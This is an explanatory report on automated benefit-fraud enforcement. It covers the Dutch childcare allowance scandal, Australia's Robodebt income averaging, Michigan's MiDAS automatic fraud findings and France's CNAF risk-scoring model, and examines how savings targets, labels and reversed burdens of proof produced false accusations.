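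The "all or nothing" rule, which predates the business case, greatly increased the amount the department could reclaim for each error it found. In 2009 the department asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the allowance at zero for parents who hadn't paid their personal contribution. He advised reducing the allowance case by case, but called the stricter reading "arguable". The department, which believed it was dealing with fraudsters, chose the stricter reading and applied it even to parents who had paid part of their contribution. The highest administrative court, the Council of State, upheld this. The department then extended the rule to administrative errors, such as a missing signature. In all these cases parents had to repay the whole year's allowance, although they had already spent it on childcare. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired a later inquiry, also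 blamed the legislature for leaving a key article of the law unclear.

A law professor testified in 2020 that if a parent with an allowance of €10,000 couldn't account for 10% of the personal contribution, the department could have reclaimed €1,000. Under all or nothing it reclaimed the full €10,000, so *v* in the threshold formula, the money recovered per true case, was ten times as high. The table applies the formula to both amounts, with a check that costs €100, as in the invented housing benefit agency, and shows how many such cases the department would have needed to earn back €25 million.

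| Rule | Recovered per case (euros) | Threshold, ignoring harm | Threshold, with €400 of harm | Cases needed for €25 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 25,000 |
| All or nothing | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 2,500 |

An agency that considered only its own finances could break even under the all-or-nothing rule by checking a group in which 99 out of 100 parents had done everything right.

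The extra €9,000 moves from the parent to the treasury, so it adds no value overall. Counting it as a loss to the parent brings *v* back to €1,000 and the threshold back to 0.10 or 0.36. The harm term *h* doesn't include this loss, because it covers only people who had nothing wrong with their claim. This parent did make a small error, so the case would appear in the department's statistics as a correct hit.

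The rule also made checks more likely to succeed, because any error was enough. In 2014 Asscher approved a project to force poorly run childminding agencies out of business, partly by stopping the allowances of parents whose records contained errors. Officials knew from the start that about 80% of the agencies had no timesheets, so the checks were bound to find errors. The project proposal described these parents as "parents committing fraud". Asscher told the inquiry that he had never thought of repayments as an instrument.

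The department's own officials tried to soften the rule, which makes it less likely that the department kept it for the revenue. In late 2014 the tax authority, which had to earn back the €25 million, proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution. Eric Wiebes, Weekers's successor, supported the idea. Officials at Social Affairs, the ministry that had contributed the €16.5 million, opposed it, and the rule stayed in place. The Dutch House of Representatives recorded their opposition in its conclusions but did not attribute it to the money. The Council of State abandoned its earlier reading of the law in October 2019, and the cabinet introduced proportionate repayments that December.

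In its final advice, *Omzien in verwondering 2* (2020), the government-appointed Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen calculated that the department had reclaimed about €4.3 billion in childcare allowance from 1.2 million people over fifteen years. Most owed fairly small amounts, which is normal when a benefit is paid in advance. But just over 90,000 people had to repay at least €10,000 each. Together they owed more than €2.1 billion, about half the total and an average of over €23,000 per person.

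Parents with such a debt could normally ask for a repayment plan based on what they could afford, and didn't have to make further payments after two years. The tax authority refused this plan if it labelled the debt as the result of malice or gross negligence. The parent then had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, or about €417 a month on a debt of €10,000. Between 2012 and 2019, the tax authority applied this label to some 25,000 to 35,000 people. When the government later reviewed a random sample, it found 94% of the labels unjustified by the standards of 2020.

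An official memo of February 2016 proposed automatically applying the label to anyone who owed more than €3,000 in childcare allowance, to clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a parent could owe that much because of a missing signature. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) presents the automatic labelling as actual practice, but the parliamentary committee wrote that the status of the memo and any follow-up were unknown.

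### Whom the risk classification model selected

In 2013 the Benefits department also began using a learned model to choose applications for review before payment. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how it worked. Staff trained the model on past applications that the department had judged correct or incorrect. The model used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare, to give each new application or change a score between 0 and 1. The "incorrect" label covered honest mistakes as well as fraud. The department's director said the model was meant to catch errors early and so spare parents large repayments later.

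The data protection authority received two descriptions of how applications were selected for review. According to one, caseworkers received the 100 highest-scoring applications each month. According to the other, they reviewed in principle every application scoring above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring ones below it. Both can be true if fewer than 100 applications a month scored above 0.8 and lower-scoring ones filled the remaining places. Caseworkers couldn't see which indicators had produced a score. A review could delay payment, and the applicant usually had to send in documents.

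One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Lacking it raised the risk score, although the director said it could not produce a high score by itself. Foreign nationals can receive the allowance if they live in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The department removed the citizenship indicator in October 2018, after retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could document the indicator's use only from March 2016, but the tax authority dated it to 2013.

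The data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful because a less intrusive method was available, and discriminatory because the distinction was out of proportion to its purpose. In 2017 the tax authority had told the regulator that nationality played no role in selecting parents for extra checks. The director of Benefits conceded in 2019 that this was incorrect or at least incomplete. Computable, a Dutch technology news site, reported that the data protection authority later imposed a €2.75 million fine for the department's handling of nationality data.

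Amnesty International called the use of the model racial profiling. The Dutch government replied that considering citizenship didn't amount to using nationality as a risk factor. That defence is weak because people's scores depended on whether they had Dutch nationality. Amnesty also infers that the tax authority saw a link between ethnicity and crime. The model alone is limited evidence for this. Someone had to decide to include the nationality indicator, but training on past cases determined how much it counted. The department's manual searches are stronger evidence. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

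The tax authority also kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence, according to *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe. The authority's risk models flagged any new signal about someone on the list for a caseworker to check, and until 2019 staff used data from the list to train and test those models. People on the list therefore faced more checks, which made further findings against them more likely. They stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average.

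Still, the risk classification model probably didn't select most of the people in the scandal. At 100 applications a month, it would have sent about 7,200 to caseworkers in the six years from 2013 to 2018. Even if the department wrongly treated all of these applicants as fraudsters, they would make up little more than a quarter of the estimated 26,000 people. This calculation is rough because the monthly number may have varied.

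Many parents came under suspicion because of the childcare agency they used. In August 2013 the anti-fraud management team set up a unit called CAF to find people who organised fraud. When the unit suspected an agency, the Benefits department could stop the allowances of all the agency's clients. Hans Blokpoel, the unit's managing director, said 80% of the clients were "bad" and 20% were "good". He later told the inquiry that these figures were assumptions. A client list used this way is a crude risk model that in effect gives every parent on it a score of 0.80.

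In the best-known case, CAF 11, the department decided in April 2014 to stop the allowances of about 302 parents. CAF didn't inspect the childcare agency until late May, and the tax authority, its investigators and prosecutors later concluded that there was no evidence of fraud at the agency. CAF sometimes looked up parents' risk scores for more information about a suspicion, but the tax authority said CAF didn't use the model to choose its cases.

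The anti-fraud management team also lowered the standard for stopping a benefit. Until February 2014 officials needed serious doubt about a claim, and from then on reasonable doubt was enough. The standard fell under political pressure, but Blankestijn didn't mention the €25 million when he explained the change. He cited the great pressure on staff to tackle fraud and his belief that fraud was widespread.

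### What the money demonstrably changed

The business case paid for new monitoring teams, but when the department risked missing the yearly sum it had to earn back, it also used other staff for monitoring. In the last months of 2018, these included the people who should have handled objections, which are the first formal way for parents to get a wrong decision corrected. As a result, Agaath Cleyndert had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks that December, on her second day as director of Benefits. The demand for money therefore prolonged the harm from existing mistakes without anyone changing the model.

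The money probably also increased the number of applications that caseworkers reviewed. The department told the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that manual review depended on available staff. The authority noted that the caseworkers' method matched the instructions for the "IST teams", which Blankestijn said the business case had paid for. If those teams reviewed the applications the model selected, more money would have let them review applications further down its ranking. Refusing an application before payment would also have produced the kind of revenue Blankestijn described.

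The link between the demand to earn money back and the model's settings is only an inference. The parliamentary committee's remit in 2020 excluded risk profiles, and the data protection authority was investigating nationality data, not the department's finances. The documented reason for removing the citizenship indicator was statistical. Amnesty International nevertheless argues that the tax authority had to justify the model by seizing enough money to cover its costs, and so had an incentive to seize as much as possible whether or not the accusations were correct. It cites the parliamentary report for the need to cover costs, but the committee described a business case for extra monitoring in general, not a requirement that the model cover its own costs.

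*Blind voor mens en recht* (Tweede Kamer, 2024), the report of a second parliamentary inquiry, gives money a larger role in its account of three decades of fraud policy across social security. It concludes that budget cuts led agencies to adopt business cases, and that the prospect of recovering money led them to look for more fraud even where there was none. It also finds that the state treated people who made small mistakes as fraudsters and violated their rights to privacy and equal treatment. These conclusions support the view that business cases made enforcement harsher, but they don't show that anyone adjusted the childcare model to bring in more money.

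Ministers distinguished between a business case and a hard target. Mark Rutte, then prime minister, told the 2020 inquiry that he found business cases only just acceptable and hard targets unwise. Weekers said the business case was fine if officials had applied it properly, but a perverse incentive if they had treated it as a target. An estimate helps a ministry decide whether to pay for checks, whereas a target commits staff to finding a certain sum even if there are fewer errors than expected. Rutte worried that an organisation that missed its sum would have to find the money elsewhere in its budget. In 2018 the Benefits department took the staff time it needed from work on parents' objections, so by then the business case was working much like a target.

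The yearly sum in the business case was small compared with the department's ordinary recoveries. According to the Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen, the department had recently been reclaiming about €200 million in childcare allowance each year, eight times as much. The committee concluded that most of the parents who had come forward with financial problems were victims of the normal working of the law, not of excessive enforcement. It found that the biased, zero-tolerance treatment of whole groups occurred mainly in 2014 and 2015. Those were the first two years of the new posts, but they also came right after the Bulgarian scandal and the creation of CAF, so we can't use the timing to separate the effect of the money from that of the political pressure.

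### Compensation in 2026

The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. It first expected several thousand victims, but 44,000 people received compensation. In March 2025 the finance ministry told parliament that it aimed to finish compensating parents by 2027 (Ministerie van Financiën, 2025).

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 parents compensated as victims had not been victims. Its findings, summarised in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), rest on seven sources close to the operation and on internal emails and memos. The government had decided that stopping an allowance without first sending a "stop letter" showed bias, because the parent had no chance to respond. Officials warned from the beginning that many of the parents compensated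 on this ground had received such letters. The successive junior ministers in charge knew about the letter records but didn't let staff use them. Earlier in 2026 the government's audit service confirmed that the records were accurate.

The ministry said it couldn't draw a well-founded conclusion about the number without reassessing every file, but it didn't explicitly deny the report. It had assumed the records were incomplete and chosen to believe parents who said they had received no letter.

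If NRC's figure is right, the government paid at least €600 million to people who didn't qualify. But a stop letter shows only that a parent had a chance to respond. A parent who received one may still have had to repay a full year's allowance over a small error. The Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen had proposed other remedies for such parents, including a review of large repayment decisions and a hardship scheme. The all-or-nothing rule may therefore have harmed some of the 20,000, even if they had no right to this compensation. The other 24,000 received at least €720 million, nearly five times the €150 million that the government would have earned back under the business case, at €25 million a year from 2014 to 2019.

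## Why did Australia and Michigan stop checking before they accused?

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government wrongly told hundreds of thousands of people that they owed it money, under a debt-recovery scheme now known as Robodebt. From 2013 to 2015, the US state of Michigan used software to find unemployed people guilty of fraud, in many cases before any official had looked at the file. Britain's tax authority kept its payroll check but moved it to the end of an enquiry. The Australian and Michigan agencies dropped the step in which staff look for an innocent explanation, so the accused had to provide one themselves.

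The main account of the Australian scheme is the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints the report's overview, which traces the scheme from the election promises to the refunds.

### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

The coalition that won the 2013 election had listed budget control and debt reduction as its second priority. Scott Morrison, who became minister for social services in December 2014, said a few weeks later that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". His department, Social Services, handled benefit law and policy. A separate department, Human Services, paid the benefits and recovered debts, and its staff came up with the scheme. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023),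 the compliance branch of Human Services was under growing pressure in 2014 to do more checks, mainly because people in government saw benefits as a good place to find savings.

The government adopted the proposal in its May 2015 budget, as part of a package it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from comparing the earnings people had reported to Human Services with what their employers had reported to the tax office.

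Human Services had made this comparison for years. Each year it picked about 20,000 files with the largest mismatches and the highest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient to see if there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to supply more specific pay details. The department could claim a debt only after these checks.

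The new measure covered 866,857 mismatches from three past financial years. At the old pace, officers would have needed 43 years to work through them. If each file took one officer a day, the job would have taken about 3,900 years of staff time. After the online system opened fully in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, fast enough to get through them all in about ten months.

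The savings estimate depended on that pace. The government expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion from these three years, or about A$1,270 per mismatch, including mismatches that would turn out to be harmless. The Royal Commission saw two mistakes in the reasoning. A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean an overpayment, and officers had already reviewed the 20,000 most suspicious files for each year, which had probably yielded most of the money. In terms of the invented housing benefit example, Human Services had already checked its best band and was forecasting as if the lower bands were nearly as good.

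Taking staff out of the checks helped the savings forecast by making each check cheaper and removing the person most likely to discover that the recipient owed nothing. The Royal Commission called the effort to minimise contact with officers "vital to the anticipated savings". Staff who designed the letters deliberately left out the compliance division's phone number so that people would have to respond online, and the department told its compliance officers to send callers back to the website.

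### How averaging created a debt

Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. The tax office's figures covered a whole period of employment, which an employer could report as the full financial year. To get fortnightly figures, the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging.

Suppose a worker earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the second half. The worker truthfully reports no income while on benefits. But the employer reported the full year as the period of employment, so the system divides A$13,000 by 26 and counts A$500 as income for every fortnight.

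| | First 13 fortnights (working, no benefit) | Last 13 fortnights (on benefit) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings reported to the benefit agency | none required | A$0 |
| Earnings assumed after averaging | A$500 | A$500 |

The worker owes nothing, but the system would still report a debt, and its size depends on the income test. Under a hypothetical test that lets people earn A$100 a fortnight and then cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each further dollar, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 over 13 fortnights. The 10% penalty that Robodebt added would bring the debt to A$2,860.

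Averaging could also miss a real overpayment. A second worker might earn the same A$13,000 in the same six months, but claim benefit during those months and report only half the pay, A$500 a fortnight. The averaged figure is also A$500, so the calculation would show no debt even though the worker had broken the rules.

The method works when pay is steady and the dates are right. Before Robodebt, officers did not use it often, and usually did so when the recipient agreed that it reflected their real income. But people on benefits are unusually likely to have irregular pay. Professor Peter Whiteford, who analysed benefit data for the inquiry, wrote in The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that about 53% of casual workers in 2014 had pay that varied from one pay period to the next. Almost none of the benefit recipients with earnings in his data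 had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. Many had also received benefits for only part of the year, like the first worker in the example.

Human Services had evidence of the problem before the budget. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% of them differed. This doesn't mean that 95% of people owed nothing, because the figure doesn't show the size or direction of the differences. But it was a clear reason not to treat an averaged figure as proof.

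### What happened when people didn't reply

Before Robodebt, if a recipient couldn't explain a mismatch, an officer contacted the employer. Robodebt's system instead averaged the tax figure and the department demanded the money, which moved the burden of proof from the agency to the recipient.

For many people, proving that they owed nothing was nearly impossible. The Royal Commission noted that the letters concerned earnings up to five years old, while the department had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients were too embarrassed to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. The department wrote to the addresses it had on file, so people who had moved might never see the letter.

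People who replied could also end up with a false debt. Some logged on and correctly confirmed the employer's name and the annual total. Nobody had warned them that the system would then spread the total over the employer's stated period. In the example above, the worker could have created the false debt of A$2,860 by confirming the true figure of A$13,000.

The department knew that many people would not respond, because about 60% of the 2,600 recipients in its May and June 2015 pilot had not. That was far more than the department had assumed in its budget estimate. A draft brief on the pilot results never went to the head of the department. The online system had the outcome the pilot had suggested, and by late January 2017, 76% of the people the system had dealt with, 99,404 in all, had debts based on averaged earnings.

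The reversed burden of proof inflated the reported hit rate here too. Human Services reported that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics read this as a 20% error rate, which favoured the department because it assumed every debt was genuine. Under the version of the scheme introduced in 2017, only about 52% of letters led to a debt. By then the minister had made staff complete a manual step before the system could average anyone's income. The letters may also have gone to different kinds of people, so we can't attribute the whole fall to that step, but the 80% figure clearly didn't measure the share of recipients who owed money.

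### Keeping the legal doubts out of the way

The old manual check was also how the department complied with the law, because officers used payslips or employer records to find out what someone had earned in each fortnight. To abolish the check, the government had to either change the law or keep quiet about what the existing law required.

Lawyers at Social Services advised in late 2014 that averaged debts might not be consistent with the legislation. In January 2015 one of the department's officials strongly advised against the proposal, and his superior, Serena Wilson, later agreed that the legal advice he had passed on was "unequivocal". Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager responsible for payment integrity, then reworded the brief for the minister. According to the Attorney-General's Department, he removed every reference to averaging and to the need for legislation. Social Services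 restored a warning about legislation, and Morrison signed the brief on 20 February. But the version that ministers approved on 25 March did not mention averaging and contained a false assurance that officials would assess income the same way as before.

The Royal Commission linked this silence to the promised savings. It concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and kept quiet, knowing that Morrison wanted it and that the government could not reach those savings without averaging. Campbell said her failure to correct it was an oversight. The inquiry also found that pressure for savings had pushed the measure into the budget before its designers thought it was ready.

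That is strong evidence that the savings figure was one reason the check was removed, though it doesn't show that everyone involved knew the debts would be unlawful. Two of the officials who developed the idea testified that they saw no conflict with the law, because the department had "always" used averaging. The inquiry found no evidence that they knew of a conflict when they first proposed the idea in June 2014.

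The government had several chances to stop. In December 2016 and January 2017 the press ran many stories about people with plainly wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry. Social Services obtained a new internal opinion that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort". When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to address the concerns in it. In his April 2017 report, the Ombudsman did not question whether the scheme was lawful, and ministers cited the report for years as proof that it was.

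An appeals tribunal ruled in March 2017 that averaging alone was not enough evidence of a debt. Human Services didn't appeal. It corrected the cases it lost and kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions. In August 2018 an outside law firm reached the same view in a draft opinion, but Social Services never had the draft finalised. The practice ended in November 2019, only after recipients had brought two court cases and the government's own Solicitor-General had given an opinion that September.

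In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reported on the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers in 2015, and Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Campbell and Morrison. Whether they had acted corruptly was a narrower question than whether they had done their jobs properly. The anti-corruption commission didn't refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because the admissions and statements it had obtained are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

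### A$4.8 billion expected, A$406 million delivered

As the scheme ran into trouble, the government came to rely on it more. It extended the checks to later financial years in two mid-year budget updates. The second extension came in December 2016, as complaints were building up, and was part of a wider benefits package whose savings contributed significantly to the government's plan for a balanced budget. The human services minister at the time believed he was bound by the Cabinet decision. The Royal Commission concluded that stopping "was never an option" because there was so much attention on the promised savings.

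In the end the scheme lost money. The Attorney-General's Department gives the Royal Commission's figures for the years from 2014–15 to 2021–22:

| | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Savings the government had budgeted for | 4,772 |
| Savings delivered | 406 |
| Cost of setting up, running and winding back the scheme | 971 |
| Net cost | 565 |

The government thus got less than 9% of the savings it had counted on, and 42 cents for each dollar it spent. British officials expect £3 for every £1. The return was low partly because the online system worked so badly that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary workers to deal with the people it had accused. From 2018 it brought in more workers from labour-hire companies. It had also overestimated how many debts there were and how large they would be.

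The Australian government had no legal right to most of the money it claimed. After the scheme collapsed, it refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in total. Some of these people had probably been overpaid, but the Royal Commission doubted that many owed enough to justify the demand. It also could not establish how many of the real debts were worth the cost of collecting.

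The first class action settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The claimants' lawyers appealed against it after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement of A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That total probably includes refunds and cancelled debts, because the Royal Commission's figure for the net cost plus the new settlement comes to only about A$1.1 billion.

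Parliament passed a law in September 2026 to protect the payments from deductions, so they will be exempt from tax and won't reduce anyone's benefits. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that claimants should have the money before the end of the year. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported that the company that funded the lawsuit has gone to the appeals court over its own payout.

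### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Australia used Robodebt to accuse people of owing money, while Michigan used its unemployment benefits system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to accuse them of fraud. Michigan began using MiDAS on new claims in October 2013 and also ran it on old ones. The Detroit Free Press's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* (2017) reported that a state lawyer told a court the search went back six years, into the recession, when claims were unusually high.

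MiDAS looked for discrepancies, such as wages an employer had reported for a period when the worker had claimed benefits. The claimant then got a questionnaire, and if no answer came back, the system could record a finding of fraud without a staff member deciding the case. The Michigan League for Public Policy, a research and advocacy group, called the questionnaire "guilty until proven innocent" because some answers could incriminate the person who gave them. The notices that followed didn't give a reason for the finding. Some people didn't learn that the state had accused them until it took money from their wages or tax refunds.

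Michigan's penalty for fraud was 400% of the overpayment, the highest in the country. The federal minimum was 15%. Someone accused of fraudulently receiving $1,000 too much would owe $5,000 in Michigan, compared with $1,150 under the federal minimum. If a check costs $100 and harm is not counted, the full penalty lowers the threshold from 10% to 2%, much as the all-or-nothing rule lowered it in the Netherlands. Automatic findings cost far less than $100 each, so their threshold could be even lower.

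The state stopped making fully automatic findings in August 2015 and later reviewed about 50,000 cases. The computer had made more than 20,000 of the findings alone, and 93% of those were wrong. Staff had some role in about 28,000 others. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 47.5%. If that rate held for all the cases involving staff, roughly 34,000 findings across both groups were false. The League gives a higher total, more than 44,000 since 2013, so it was probably counting a wider set of cases.

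The agency also published its reasons for the 6,872 reversals in cases that had involved staff:

| Reason for the reversal | Share | Approximate cases |
|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% | 4,950 |
| The claimant gave new information when the agency got in touch | 15% | 1,030 |
| Information had arrived after the decision and was already on file | 7.5% | 515 |
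| There had been no overpayment | 5% | 345 |
| The appeals body had sent the case back | 0.5% | 35 |

Michigan's most common error was nearly identical to Australia's. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first ten weeks of a quarter, loses the job, and claims benefits for the last three weeks. Averaged over all 13 weeks, the pay is $500 a week, so the person seems to have worked while claiming. This mistake led to a debt and a 10% penalty in Australia and to a finding of fraud in Michigan, although a quarterly average can't show what a claimant intended.

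The reasons for the reversals also show that, in more than a fifth of them, the agency could have caught the error just by contacting the claimant or reading what was already in the file. But when staff took part in the original decisions, they used the same averaged wages as the computer, and nearly half of their findings were also reversed. A human check removes false positives only if the checker looks for evidence the system doesn't have.

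A reversal didn't always mean that the claimant was innocent. The agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't, so some of the people it cleared may have been overpaid, and a few may have cheated. The reviews are better understood as showing how many accusations the state could support once it had to prove them.

### Michigan's gain and Michigan's intentions

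Michigan's account for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to about $160 million in December 2016. According to the Detroit Free Press, most of this money came from people accused of fraud. The account was part of a fund that normally paid to run the Talent Investment Agency, which included the unemployment agency, so the organisation that made the fraud findings had an interest in the income. In January 2017 Governor Rick Snyder signed a law that took $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget. The same day he signed another law that barred the unemployment agency from finding anyone guilty of fraud without human verification.

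It is much less clear how much of the $160 million came from false accusations. By December 2016 the state had refunded about $5.4 million to 2,571 people. By the following May it had refunded another $722,093 in cases it reviewed that year. It owed refunds in 13% of the decisions those reviews reversed. The refunds total about $6.1 million, or 4% of the account's growth. The true share is probably higher, because the reviews were unfinished and the agency lacked addresses for some of the people it owed. Jennifer Lord, the lawyer behind a class action against the state, said it had unlawfully taken tens of millions. But the growth is measured from 2011, two years before MiDAS began, so some of it may be unrelated to the system.

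So in 13% of the reversals, the agency had collected money from someone whose fraud it could not prove. False positives could bring in money, as they could for the hypothetical housing benefit agency.

The courts took years to deal with the consequences. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) describes a 2017 settlement in Zynda, changes to the law the same year, and the Michigan Supreme Court's 2022 ruling in Bauserman that people could seek damages for violations of the state constitution. A court approved a $20 million settlement in 2024, about an eighth of what the penalty account had gained by the end of 2016. A time limit kept people whose money the state had seized before 9 September 2012 from joining the class action.

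This evidence proves that Michigan gained from fraud penalties, at least some of them paid by people it had falsely accused, but not that officials designed MiDAS to produce that gain. Dedyaev notes that the state presented the growth of the penalty fund as an achievement, which shows that it welcomed the money after collecting it. The budget transfer came more than three years after the system started, and Snyder's spokeswoman said earlier administrations had made similar transfers. Proving that officials designed the system to raise money would require evidence from the planning stage, such as a forecast that included penalties from unchecked findings or an instruction to loosen the rules to raise more.

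Evidence from the planning stage in Australia shows that officials built Robodebt to save money, though not that they set out to take it from people who owed nothing. They forecast savings that they could reach only by averaging, and designed the letters to keep people away from staff. Yet Australia lost heavily on the scheme while Michigan's penalty account grew about fiftyfold, so the size of a government's gain is a poor guide to what it intended.

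## What changes when a model is taught to find overpaid money?

Robodebt and MiDAS applied fixed rules, so somebody had to write down what counted as a discrepancy. With a learned model, officials make a similar decision when they choose the label it is trained to predict. They may say they are looking for fraud but choose a label that covers any mistake above a certain sum. This choice largely determines whom the agency checks first, though it can look technical.

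### How the French score works

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), France's family benefits fund, pays benefits to 13.8 million households a month through its local offices. These benefits include family allowances, housing aid, a minimum income called RSA, and the *prime d'activité*, a top-up for people in low-paid work. The fund calculates a risk score for every household each month, and inspectors at the local offices choose whom to check from a list sorted by score.

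CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) reports 166,000 checks from this list in 2024, less than 1% of all the fund's checks. That share understates the model's importance, because 92% of all checks were automatic corrections based on data from other agencies. The list led to 46% of inspectors' on-site checks. On these visits, inspectors can arrive unannounced, question neighbours and go through bank records, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France’s Mass Profiling Machine*.

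Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, worked with the newspaper Le Monde, which obtained the full code of the models used from 2010 to 2020 and a redacted version of their successor. All three are logistic regressions. Each trait of a household has a weight, and the program adds the weights up to a raw score *z*. It then turns *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

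A raw score of 0 gives a final score of 0.50, a raw score of 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. A trait therefore changes the final score most when the household's score is near 0.50.

A weight can also be read as an odds ratio, the number by which a trait multiplies the odds. The fund has published the odds ratios for the model it introduced in January 2026. Suppose a household with no distinguishing traits scores 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19. A second household receives between €200 and €1,400 a month in benefits (odds ratio 1.5), including more than €250 of *prime d'activité* (2.7), and has answered the question about maintenance payments on its quarterly income return (1.9). Its odds are 7.7 times as high, so it scores 0.29. A couple who both work (0.8) and earn at least twice the minimum wage (0.5) score 0.02.

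The maintenance question shows how a variable's name can mislead. The odds ratio is 1.9 whether the household reports receiving maintenance or none, so the variable probably identifies households that have to file a quarterly return, rather than separated parents.

The scores are useful for ranking households, but they overstate the probability of an overpayment. Of the households flagged by the model in use since about 2020, 89% had a score of at least 0.6. If those scores had been calibrated, more than half of the flagged households would have had an overpayment, but Lighthouse Reports found that only 35% had to repay anything. That is still well above the roughly 15% in random checks from 2016 and 2017. In another 17% of the model's checks, the fund owed the household money.

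### Why irregular incomes score high

The model learns to predict whether a household has been overpaid at least €600 in total, over a period of at least six months. Lighthouse Reports describes the label as €600 a month, but the fund's own note gives it as a total, averaging €100 a month. The label does not depend on intent. Of the 12,000 randomly checked households that the fund used to build the new model, 18% met the definition.

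These households differ from French households in general because some benefits are much easier to get wrong than others. RSA and the *prime d'activité* depend on income that people declare every three months. A cleaner with changing hours must report several different amounts correctly each time, while a retired couple with a fixed pension has little to report. If one benefit counts as income for another, a single mistake can also lead to two overpayments. The table lists some of the traits in the version of the model that covers payments made before a 2025 reform of the income returns.

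| Trait | Share of such households with the label | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 4% | 0.5 |
| A legal guardian manages the file | 6% | 0.3 |
| Both partners work | 8% | 0.8 |
| One partner has no job | 29% | 1.3 |
| Two or more changes in RSA entitlement within two years | 37% | 1.3 |
| More than €250 a month of *prime d'activité* | 42% | 2.7 |
| A change in self-employment within two years | 46% | 1.8 |

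Having a legal guardian lowers a household's odds more than any other trait in the model. People with guardians are rarely privileged, but they have someone to help with the forms. The label therefore seems to measure how hard it is to declare one's circumstances correctly, at least as much as any wish to deceive.

Households with no income were less likely to have had a long and large overpayment (15%) than those earning less than 0.4 times the minimum wage (26%), because they have no income to misreport. The fund cites this in defending the model and points out that random selection would lead to more checks on households with no income.

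The €600 minimum also matters because a household that receives €80 a month can't be overpaid by €100 a month, however careless or dishonest it is. Households that depend on large benefits can easily exceed the minimum, and the odds rise accordingly, by a factor of 1.9 for those receiving more than €1,400 a month. A label based on the size of an overpayment therefore directs checks towards the people who would lose the most if the fund stopped their benefits.

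### A target for fraud, a label for mistakes

The fund's multi-year agreement with the state, the *convention d'objectifs et de gestion*, also set a goal of €310 million in detected fraud for 2019. Vincent Mazauric, then the fund's director general, reported €323.7 million at a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d’enquête relative à la lutte contre les fraudes aux prestations sociales* (2020). The 2018 figure was €304.6 million. Local offices found just under €900 million of overpayments of all kinds in a year, so fraud was a little over a third of the total.

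Mazauric also told the inquiry that data mining had become the main way of finding files to check. The model was therefore helping the fund reach its target. But none of the fund's published explanations of the label from 2025 and 2026 mentions the target, and the label doesn't match it. The target counted fraud, for which officials must show intent, while the model looks for any overpayment that is large enough and lasts long enough.

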